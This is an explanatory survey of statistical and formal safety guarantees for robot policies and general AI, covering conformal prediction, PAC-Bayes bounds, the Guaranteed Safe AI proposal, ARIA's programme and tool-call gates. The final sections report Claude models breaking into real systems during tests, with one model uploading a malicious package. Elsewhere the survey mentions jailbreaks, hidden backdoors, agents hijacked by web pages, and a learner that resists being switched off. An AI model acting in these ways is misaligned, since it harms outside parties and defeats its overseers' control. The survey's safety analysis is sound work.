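The scenario approach bounds the failure rate of a safety rule that was fitted to sampled runs. Suppose a developer fits a rule with d adjustable numbers so that it holds in all N runs. If the fitting problem is convex, which rules out misleading local optima, the rule's failure rate has the same upper limit as that of a fixed rule that failed in d − 1 of N runs. Roughly speaking, this is because the developer could have used each extra number to avoid a failure in one run. With d = 1, this gives the 3/n rule, and about 300 runs are enough to show a failure rate below 1%. With d = 10, about 1,570 runs are needed. A network with a million weights would need about 100 million,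 but the theorem wouldn't apply to it because training a network isn't a convex problem.

Prashant and Easwaran's *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore applies the bound to two flat boundaries, which are simpler than the policy. A network compresses a robot's observations into a short list of numbers, and the method fits a cautious boundary and a generous one to those numbers. It then trains the policy further on states that lie between the two. For a simulated four-legged robot, this narrowed the estimated range for the probability of a violation from 11–41% to 9–18%.

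PAC-Bayes bounds suit neural networks better, because they depend on how far training moved the policy and not on how many weights it has. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, used them for robots that must work at once in places they have never seen. The developer has N example environments, drawn independently from one distribution, and treats a whole run in one environment as a single example with a cost between 0 and 1. Before looking at the examples, the developer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over policies. Training turns it into another distribution, P, from which the robot draws its policy. In a standard form of the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost in new environments is at most

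average training cost + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N))

where KL(P‖P₀) measures how much P differs from P₀. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.07 if training changed nothing and 0.12 if the difference is 20. A policy that memorised the examples would have a low training cost but a large KL term.

Majumdar and colleagues used a tighter version of the bound to train a small drone on 1,000 simulated obstacle courses. The bound guaranteed that the drone would cross at least 88.6% of new courses without a collision. The real drone, flying with a simulated depth sensor, succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This agrees with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it, since the same result fits any true success rate from about 68% to 99%. The guarantee also assumes that new courses come from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

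### From a simulator to a real machine

A simulator makes millions of runs practical, but its conditions never exactly match those of the real machine. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) tested whether certificates like those of SMC-ES carry over to hardware. They trained very small networks to fly a quadrotor drone. Some networks controlled the rotors directly, and others added corrections to a conventional controller based on an approximate model of the drone.

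In simulation, the networks with a conventional controller received certificates at all five network sizes, while the direct networks received them at three or four, depending on how often they chose an action. The certificates for networks with a conventional controller also covered a larger region of starting states on average. On the real drone, the best direct network completed its course, but the best one with a conventional controller crashed at both control rates. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between the conventional controller's model and the real drone, and say that whether the certificates hold in the real world depends on the simulator's accuracy.

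*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) compared policies from early and late in training and found that they needed a large certified region to succeed on hardware, though the crashes show that a large region doesn't guarantee success.

A similar mismatch can arise between a developer's approximate mathematical model and a detailed simulator. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses samples from the simulator to bound the distance between the simulator's average next state and the model's prediction. The bound depends on the state and action, and holds over the whole state space with a stated probability. A developer could then look for a controller that tolerates any error within the bound. The method requires knowing how sharply behaviour can change between the sampled states,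 and the bound doesn't cover the difference between the simulator and the real machine.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, offer a safety test whose validity doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy. The method trains a new policy in the simulator but tests it on real runs of an older, trusted policy, using importance weights as in off-policy evaluation. A policy counts as safe if its average cost is below a limit. A poor simulator still wastes real data on policies that fail the test.

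The firm may check the results as they come in and stop as soon as they are good enough, because Tangri and Calliess use a bound based on betting. An ordinary confidence bound would not be valid here, since each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result. Leaving out the importance weights, suppose the firm accepts falls in up to 10% of runs. A gambler starts with £1 and bets half her money on each run being free of falls, at odds that would be fair if the robot fell in exactly 10% of runs. A run without a fall increases her money by one eighteenth, and a fall halves it. If the robot falls more often than that, she loses money on average. So if the true rate is 10% or more, she has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20, for the same reason as the gambler in the section on trained policies.

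If she reaches £20, the firm can approve the robot with 95% confidence. Reaching £20 takes 56 runs in a row without a fall. If she staked all her money on every run, it would take 29, almost exactly the number given by the 3/n rule, but a single fall would leave her with nothing.

A firm that keeps updating its policy needs many such tests. Tangri and Calliess divide the total permitted risk into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than 1, however many tests are run. When a policy passes, its share carries over to the next test. In their experiments, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy was provably at most 10%.

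The method was tested on three tasks, using simulators that were deliberately too optimistic and "real" environments that were also simulated. It met its guarantee on all three and earned more reward than the other safe methods. High-confidence policy improvement was also safe but barely improved on the initial policy. Learning directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit.

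The test needs a known cap on the importance weights, so in practice the new policy must stay close to the old one. If the true weights exceed the cap, the test underestimates the cost. The test also assumes that the runs are independent and that conditions don't change.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a margin of error for each new prediction instead of a single failure rate. Suppose a program predicts how long each delivery will take, and the firm wants a range with a coverage rate of 90%. It proceeds as follows:

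1. Collect 99 deliveries that the program did not train on.
2. Give each one a score, here the difference between the predicted and actual times.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 12 seconds.
4. For a new delivery, report the predicted time plus or minus 12 seconds.

This works if the 99 old deliveries and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every order of the 100 is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is within the threshold if its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. For n calibration cases and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the calibration score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

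The proof uses only ranks, so it requires no model of how delivery times vary. It holds even if the program's predictions are bad, but the range is then wide.

The 90% coverage rate is an average over both calibration sets and deliveries. With 99 cases per set, about one set in 20 gives a threshold whose true coverage rate is below 85%. Larger sets reduce this variation.

The 90% guarantee is also an average over inputs, so the range could be right for every nearby office and wrong for every distant one. Without assumptions about the data, no method can promise 90% for each office and still give useful ranges. Suppose there are so many offices that the calibration data almost certainly leave out a particular one. Deliveries there might take 40 seconds or 40 hours, and the data would look the same. To keep its promise either way, the method would usually have to report a range that includes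 both times. The same argument applies to any other time and to every office missing from the data, so the ranges would have to include almost every possible time. The firm can, however, calibrate separately for a few groups chosen in advance, such as the offices on each floor, if it has enough data for each.

### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model lists four possible actions, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a confidence to each. The program uses up to 400 examples with known right answers to calculate how much confidence an option needs to stay in the prediction set. The robot carries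 out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks the person to choose if there are several.

A coverage rate of 90% per step is not enough for a task with several steps, because errors add up over the run. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* likewise warns that better calibration of each step doesn't guarantee calibration over a whole run.

Ren and colleagues therefore treat each run as one case and score it by the step where the model had the least confidence in the right action. If that step passes the threshold, all the others do too. The calibration runs contain only right actions. The robot stays on the same kind of path as long as the right action is in the set and the person picks it, so its own choices don't make the calibration data out of date.

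They tested this with a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. The target success rate was 75%. Over 50 trials, the robot planned correctly in 76% and completed the task in 74%. Much of this success came from the person, since the robot asked for help in 92% of trials. Without help, it planned correctly in only 41%. In a separate kitchen task, planning success stayed above the target when the language model was replaced with one biased towards certain answer letters, but the robot asked for help in 86% of trials, up from 67%.

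The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the objects accurately, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action.

### When a new policy changes the data

Most learners change their behavior after their calibration data is collected. Suppose that 90 of the 99 calibration deliveries took the long route, with prediction errors of up to 12 seconds, and the other nine took the short route, with larger errors. The threshold for 90% coverage is then 12 seconds. If a new policy always takes the short route, where errors exceed 12 seconds, coverage falls from 90% to zero.

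The firm can fix this by giving the calibration cases importance weights. Here the long-route cases get zero weight, so only the nine short-route cases count. The new delivery's error is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks among itself and these nine, so a range set by the largest of the nine errors gives 90% coverage. With only eight short-route cases, no finite range would guarantee 90%.

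Another repair adjusts the range as results come in. After each miss, the program widens the margin by 0.9 seconds, and after each hit it narrows it by 0.1. If errors never exceed a minute, the margin can't grow or shrink forever, so there must be about nine hits for every miss. Over 10,000 deliveries, the number of misses differs from 1,000 by at most about 61, even if an opponent chooses the deliveries. Adaptive conformal inference is a well-known method of this type. It requires the result of every prediction, and it limits only the long-run share of misses, so all the misses in a month could fall on the same day.

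A developer can also limit how much a policy update changes the score of a whole run. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset for the difference between successive policies, because a threshold calibrated under one policy isn't directly valid for the next. The offset requires a known bound on how much the policy change can raise a run's score.

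In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use calibration to choose the policy itself. They start from a safe policy and a better but untested one. For each action, they take the smaller of the new policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability, then rescale the results to sum to 1. As β increases, the resulting policy shifts from the safe policy to the new one.

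Suppose the safe policy takes the short route 5% of the time and the new one 90%. With β = 0.5, the mixture takes it 20% of the time, and with β = 2, 50%. If the robot falls on one short trip in ten and the firm accepts falls on up to 2% of deliveries, β = 0.5 is the highest acceptable value. The fall rate is unknown to the program, so it raises β step by step, estimates the risk from weighted past data, and stops before the estimate exceeds the limit. The estimate always counts the next delivery as a worst-case loss.

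Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss stays within the limit, apart from a small term that depends on how much one calibration case can change β. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without the method, the share of proposals that broke the problem's constraints rose above 80%. The method kept this share close to the chosen limit. With limits above 60%, it also found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled model, probably because it wasted fewer trials. Limits this high would be unsafe for a robot near a staircase, though they are acceptable in a search for molecules.

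Exact weights are impractical to compute after several rounds, because each policy was trained on data from earlier ones. The calculation must include every order in which the data could have arrived, and 20 cases can be ordered in about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways. Prinster and colleagues use an approximation in practice, but their proof covers only exact weights.

Their guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, so a firm with an unlucky set may deploy a policy whose risk is above the limit. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) instead aim to keep the probability of deploying such a policy below δ in every round. They estimate how far the program might underestimate the risk of any candidate policy, and add that margin to every risk estimate. If no policy then meets the limit, the system can return to its safe one. In tests on tasks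 that included safe question answering and filtering medical claims, the method kept risk at the target level. The proof holds only as the number of rounds tends to infinity, so it gives no exact probability for the first hundred rounds.

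## How far the guarantees reach for general AI systems

The delivery robot has 81 states and one obvious danger. A general AI system, such as a language model that writes software, answers medical questions and browses the web for its users, has far too many states to list and could cause many different kinds of harm across its tasks. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers of sufficiently powerful systems should still have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do.

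### Specification, world model and verifier

The proposal has three parts. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model predicts how the system's outputs will affect the world. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right. The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so the system itself may be a network that nobody understands.

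One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires the machine to reject sequences that could help produce a pathogen or toxin. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the verifier must show that the risk from each order stays below a conservative limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a black-box simulator learned from data to models that experts have fully audited or derived from physics. Specifications range from the verdicts of human judges, through handwritten rules for narrow properties, to a complete description of what people want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. For a strong guarantee, a verifier that stops after a finite time must at least be able to quantify how much it has left unchecked.

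The world model doesn't have to predict everything. When modelling people, it can include many possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then checks the system against all of them, as a classical shield does. The model can also allow for its own errors, but a small chance of error at each step still adds up over a long plan.

### The argument for trying

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot justify enough confidence in an AI system's safety. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone who trains a model can also hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find. The paper compares AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers later used better theory to bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

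Proponents of formal guarantees also expect practical benefits. Developers must repeat thorough tests for each new system, but they could reuse a good specification and verifier. Regulators could dispute a stated assumption, and rival countries could check each other's proofs without trusting each other.

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and in that case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every harmful plan. They also argue, more convincingly, that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down.

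### Whether anyone can model the relevant part of the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not physical machines. Engineers used a verification tool to show that internal bugs would not crash the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their proof didn't cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

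Dickson argues that researchers have neither the models nor the data for the most serious threats. To predict exactly how a new virus affects people, a program would have to simulate years in the life of a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain.

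A commenter on the post replied that nobody had proposed to simulate whole bodies. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make the pathogens on a given list. This answers the objection with a weaker guarantee, since the machine might still make a dangerous virus that is not on the list.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. Another commenter doubted that this would help prevent harm to other systems, even in pure software. For example, a program might send a database server on the internet a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug. A proof that this can't happen would need a description of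 every server the program might contact, including bugs that nobody has found.

Omohundro then described the more limited aim of protecting infrastructure. An untrusted AI system would design software or hardware together with a proof that a stated class of attackers can't break it, and a small trusted program would check the proof. A critic pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem, and thought the most dangerous period would be the one before all AI systems run on proven infrastructure.

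Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine is the one the proof describes. A user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that reveals tampering, but somebody would still have to make and inspect that hardware.

Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likewise considers the biological proposals far beyond current science. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but does not think this can replace work on AI safety, partly because developers who gave up generally capable AI to pursue it would be uncompetitive.

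### What changes when proofs are cheap

Omohundro wrote that several experts expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD. AI systems have since gone further. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an open problem about how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer, and a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean. Scott Aaronson describes this and other results in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

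A verifier can therefore use a much better proof search than Dalrymple and colleagues could in 2024. The search doesn't have to be trustworthy, because Lean rejects faulty proofs. But no search can find a valid proof that an unsafe system is safe, and some true statements may have only impractically long proofs.

Lean also can't check whether a theorem states what its user meant. Suppose a firm asks an AI to write a program that sorts customer records by date, and specifies only that the output must be in date order. A program that deletes every record meets this specification, because an empty list is in order. The firm must add that the output contains the same records as the input. Those two conditions are enough to specify sorting, but nobody has a comparable set of conditions for "give no harmful advice".

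Lean can't check whether the world model is accurate, so a proof about the delivery robot is only as reliable as the robot's map of the wet floor. Dickson had already expected AI to help with proofs, but argued that modelling and specification were the harder part. The new results support Omohundro's forecast but don't refute Dickson's argument.

There are also questions that a perfectly honest system can't answer. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can meet all three of these strict definitions.

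Such a conflict can arise with a program built to contradict the system. The program asks the system, "Will this program run forever?" If the system answers "yes", the program stops. If it gives any other reply, or none, the program runs forever. Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so a safe system must not answer. The program then runs forever, and a person who trusts the system can work this out, although the system can't give that answer. This limits how much a safe system can answer but doesn't make it dangerous. The limit also matters less to engineers who, as Omohundro recommends, verify only software they designed to be verified.

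### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme that Dalrymple launched at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original thesis, from early 2024, was that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. The programme would demonstrate this approach in business and safety-critical tasks, and so help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only this way.

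The plan changed as AI improved faster than expected. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and build better tools for general ones. The programme later cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA explains that developers had made powerful models openly available, which the programme had hoped they might not do.

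Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18m from training AI models to building tools that let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together. It is due to end in late 2027.

Eight projects now share £22m to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from code on millions of Android devices to systems that contain AI agents. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA planned such work in eight-week sprints so that teams could keep raising their goals.

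Proofs that are easy to produce are well suited to cybersecurity because much of the world model already exists. A programming language has exact rules, and engineers can often state precisely what a program must never do, such as reveal a key. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) describes the result as proof that "a system's behaviour is confined to its specification". Ammann expects that what people must still trust will mostly be the specifications and assumptions, which they will have to audit carefully. The programme therefore also funds tools that look for hidden assumptions and cases where a specification permits something its author didn't intend.

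### Guarantees for the learning algorithm itself

Kosoy, whose delegative reinforcement learning uses an advisor to avoid traps, hopes to prove guarantees about general learning algorithms directly. No algorithm can learn everything, but human brains and deep networks learn a great variety of things. Kosoy infers that they are good at learning a certain class of environments, and that this class probably has a simple mathematical description. With that description, researchers could prove how well an algorithm performs and state precisely what a safe one must do.

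Kosoy argues that if intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks that evolved for prehistoric problems, it would be surprising that humans later landed on the Moon. A critic suggested another possibility, that intelligence consists of many innovations that each help a little with a wide range of tasks. Kosoy replied that only a few of these innovations might matter for the broad measures used in learning theory, such as whether computing time grows polynomially.

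Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that human-level learning algorithms with strong guarantees exist. Byrnes argues that a learner can't invent a concept as useful as entropy just by eliminating wrong hypotheses. It also has to direct its attention, notice patterns and plan how to investigate them. A system that plans to understand the world might also plan to stop people from switching it off. A proof that such a learner performs well would therefore need a long lemma showing that its goals are the intended ones, and proving that lemma would already solve the main safety problem.

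Kosoy answered that a proof can cover concepts nobody has thought of yet, just as the programmers of the Go-playing program AlphaGo did not foresee its strategies. Byrnes pointed out that nobody has a performance guarantee for AlphaGo or for the brain. Kosoy agreed, but said that the purpose of research is to find what people don't yet have. The success of brains and deep networks shows that powerful learning algorithms exist, but it doesn't show that anybody can prove useful bounds for them, so neither argument is decisive. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Kosoy's project on learning-theoretic AI safety as closed.

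### A predictor that estimates harm

Byrnes's argument also bears on a proposal to separate prediction from action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals in the world. It could also serve as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause various harms and blocking the action if that probability is above a limit.

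The estimate would come from many theories, each weighted by how well it explains the data. Suppose one theory has 90% of the weight and gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, while another has 10% and gives it a 20% chance. The weighted average is about 2.1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% blocks the action. A guardrail that used only the more likely theory would allow it. A more cautious guardrail could use the highest estimate from any plausible theory, here 20%, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agents do. That estimate is an upper bound on the real risk if one of the plausible theories is correct.

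Nobody can do this calculation exactly for theories of the whole world, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate it. In the ideal case, their training gives a network with the right probabilities, but a developer would not know how wrong the network is after a given amount of training. Somebody also still has to define "harm", and an agent that proposes many actions may find the ones whose risk the network underestimates, just as a planner finds the mistakes of an imperfect checker.

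Bengio and colleagues propose several ways to keep the predictor from acquiring goals. For example, its training objective would not depend on anything it causes in the world, so influencing events could not improve its training score. If Byrnes is right, a predictor good enough to discover new science would need some of the planning this design tries to exclude.

### Limits on total error

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, considered what developers could assume about a good predictor without knowing where its data will come from. An online guarantee limits how much the predictor's total error over a sequence of questions can exceed that of the best member of some class, such as all human experts. It holds even if the questions change over time or an adversary picks them.

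Such a bound does not restrict which questions the predictor gets wrong. Suppose a program makes 100,000 routine predictions, each with an error 0.01 lower than the best expert's, so that its total error is 1,000 points lower. It could then get 1,000 important predictions completely wrong, each with an error one point higher than the expert's, and still match the expert's total.

Christiano proposes comparing the program with improved versions of itself. One version would use the program for routine questions and ask a person about the important ones. It would beat the original by 1,000 points, so a program that matched all its improved versions couldn't behave as the original does. Christiano still found the approach unsatisfying, but preferred it to assumptions about the distribution of data.

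Online guarantees are most useful when each mistake is tolerable and the right answer becomes known afterwards. A firm may accept 20 faulty software updates if it can reverse each one, but not if each is a disaster. If nobody can check the answers to some type of question, the program gets no feedback on those answers and may learn to predict what its trainers would say instead of what is true.

### What the proofs about language-model agents cover

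A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that send email, make payments or change files. Developers can place a gate between the model and its tools that checks each call against a written policy. The policy for an office assistant might forbid payments above £500 and email to addresses outside the firm. If every call must pass through the gate, and the gate applies the rules correctly, no call that breaks them will run. As with a shield, the proof doesn't depend on the model, so it holds even if a malicious web page has hijacked the agent.

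The proof covers the calls but not their consequences. The assistant could still pay £2,000 in four parts, pay the wrong supplier, or email false figures to a colleague. A gate that records past calls can limit the daily total, but to detect false figures it would need access to the true ones. The rules must also be exact enough for a program to apply. If a second language model decides whether a call is "appropriate", the firm has only that model's error rate instead of a proof.

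The main kinds of proof available for language models in 2025 and 2026 cover different properties:

| Method | Property proved | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on tool calls | Every call carried out obeys the coded rules | Harm from permitted calls |
| Calibrated threshold for answering | The average error rate among answered questions is within a limit | Any particular answer, or new kinds of question |
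| Risk control across policy updates | The chance of deploying a policy above the risk limit stays below δ as the number of rounds grows without limit | The first hundred rounds |
| Program with a machine-checked proof | The program meets its formal specification | Mistakes in the specification |

None of these proves that the model itself has safe goals or will behave well in a new situation. Verifiers can't yet analyse networks anywhere near the size of a leading language model. ARIA is still funding a project at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents.

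Delgrange proposes having a language model write the world model as well. When the warehouse robot finds a corridor blocked, the language model would revise the formal goal and write a small program describing the new situation. A model checker would then look for errors, and the language model would correct them. The checker could prove that a plan is safe in the program, but confirming that the program describes the warehouse would require observation. Delgrange notes that current methods for verification during learning need an accurate model of the dangers, need fully known dynamics, or don't scale to large problems.

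### How developers justify safety now

Developers of leading models currently rely on tests, monitoring and written arguments. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

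An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited can be correct, but it weakens as models become more capable. It also has no verifier in Dalrymple and colleagues' sense, because people judge what the model could do and how it might behave, and no calculation connects those judgements to a bound on the probability of harm.

A second case shows how a false assumption about the environment can defeat a safety argument. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had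 discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

A proof that the tests were harmless would have had to assume that they could not reach anything outside the simulation. That assumption was false, so even a flawless proof would not have protected anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a safe backup if there are signs that its world model is wrong, which in this case would have included a reply from a real server.

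The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considered incidents of this kind in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). The committee lists independent verification of safety claims and enforceable containment among the gaps in current regulation. Containment is a promising target for formal methods because engineers can specify it exactly: no message from the test machine may reach an outside network. They could prove that the software controlling the connection enforces this rule, but somebody would still have to check that the machine has no other connection.
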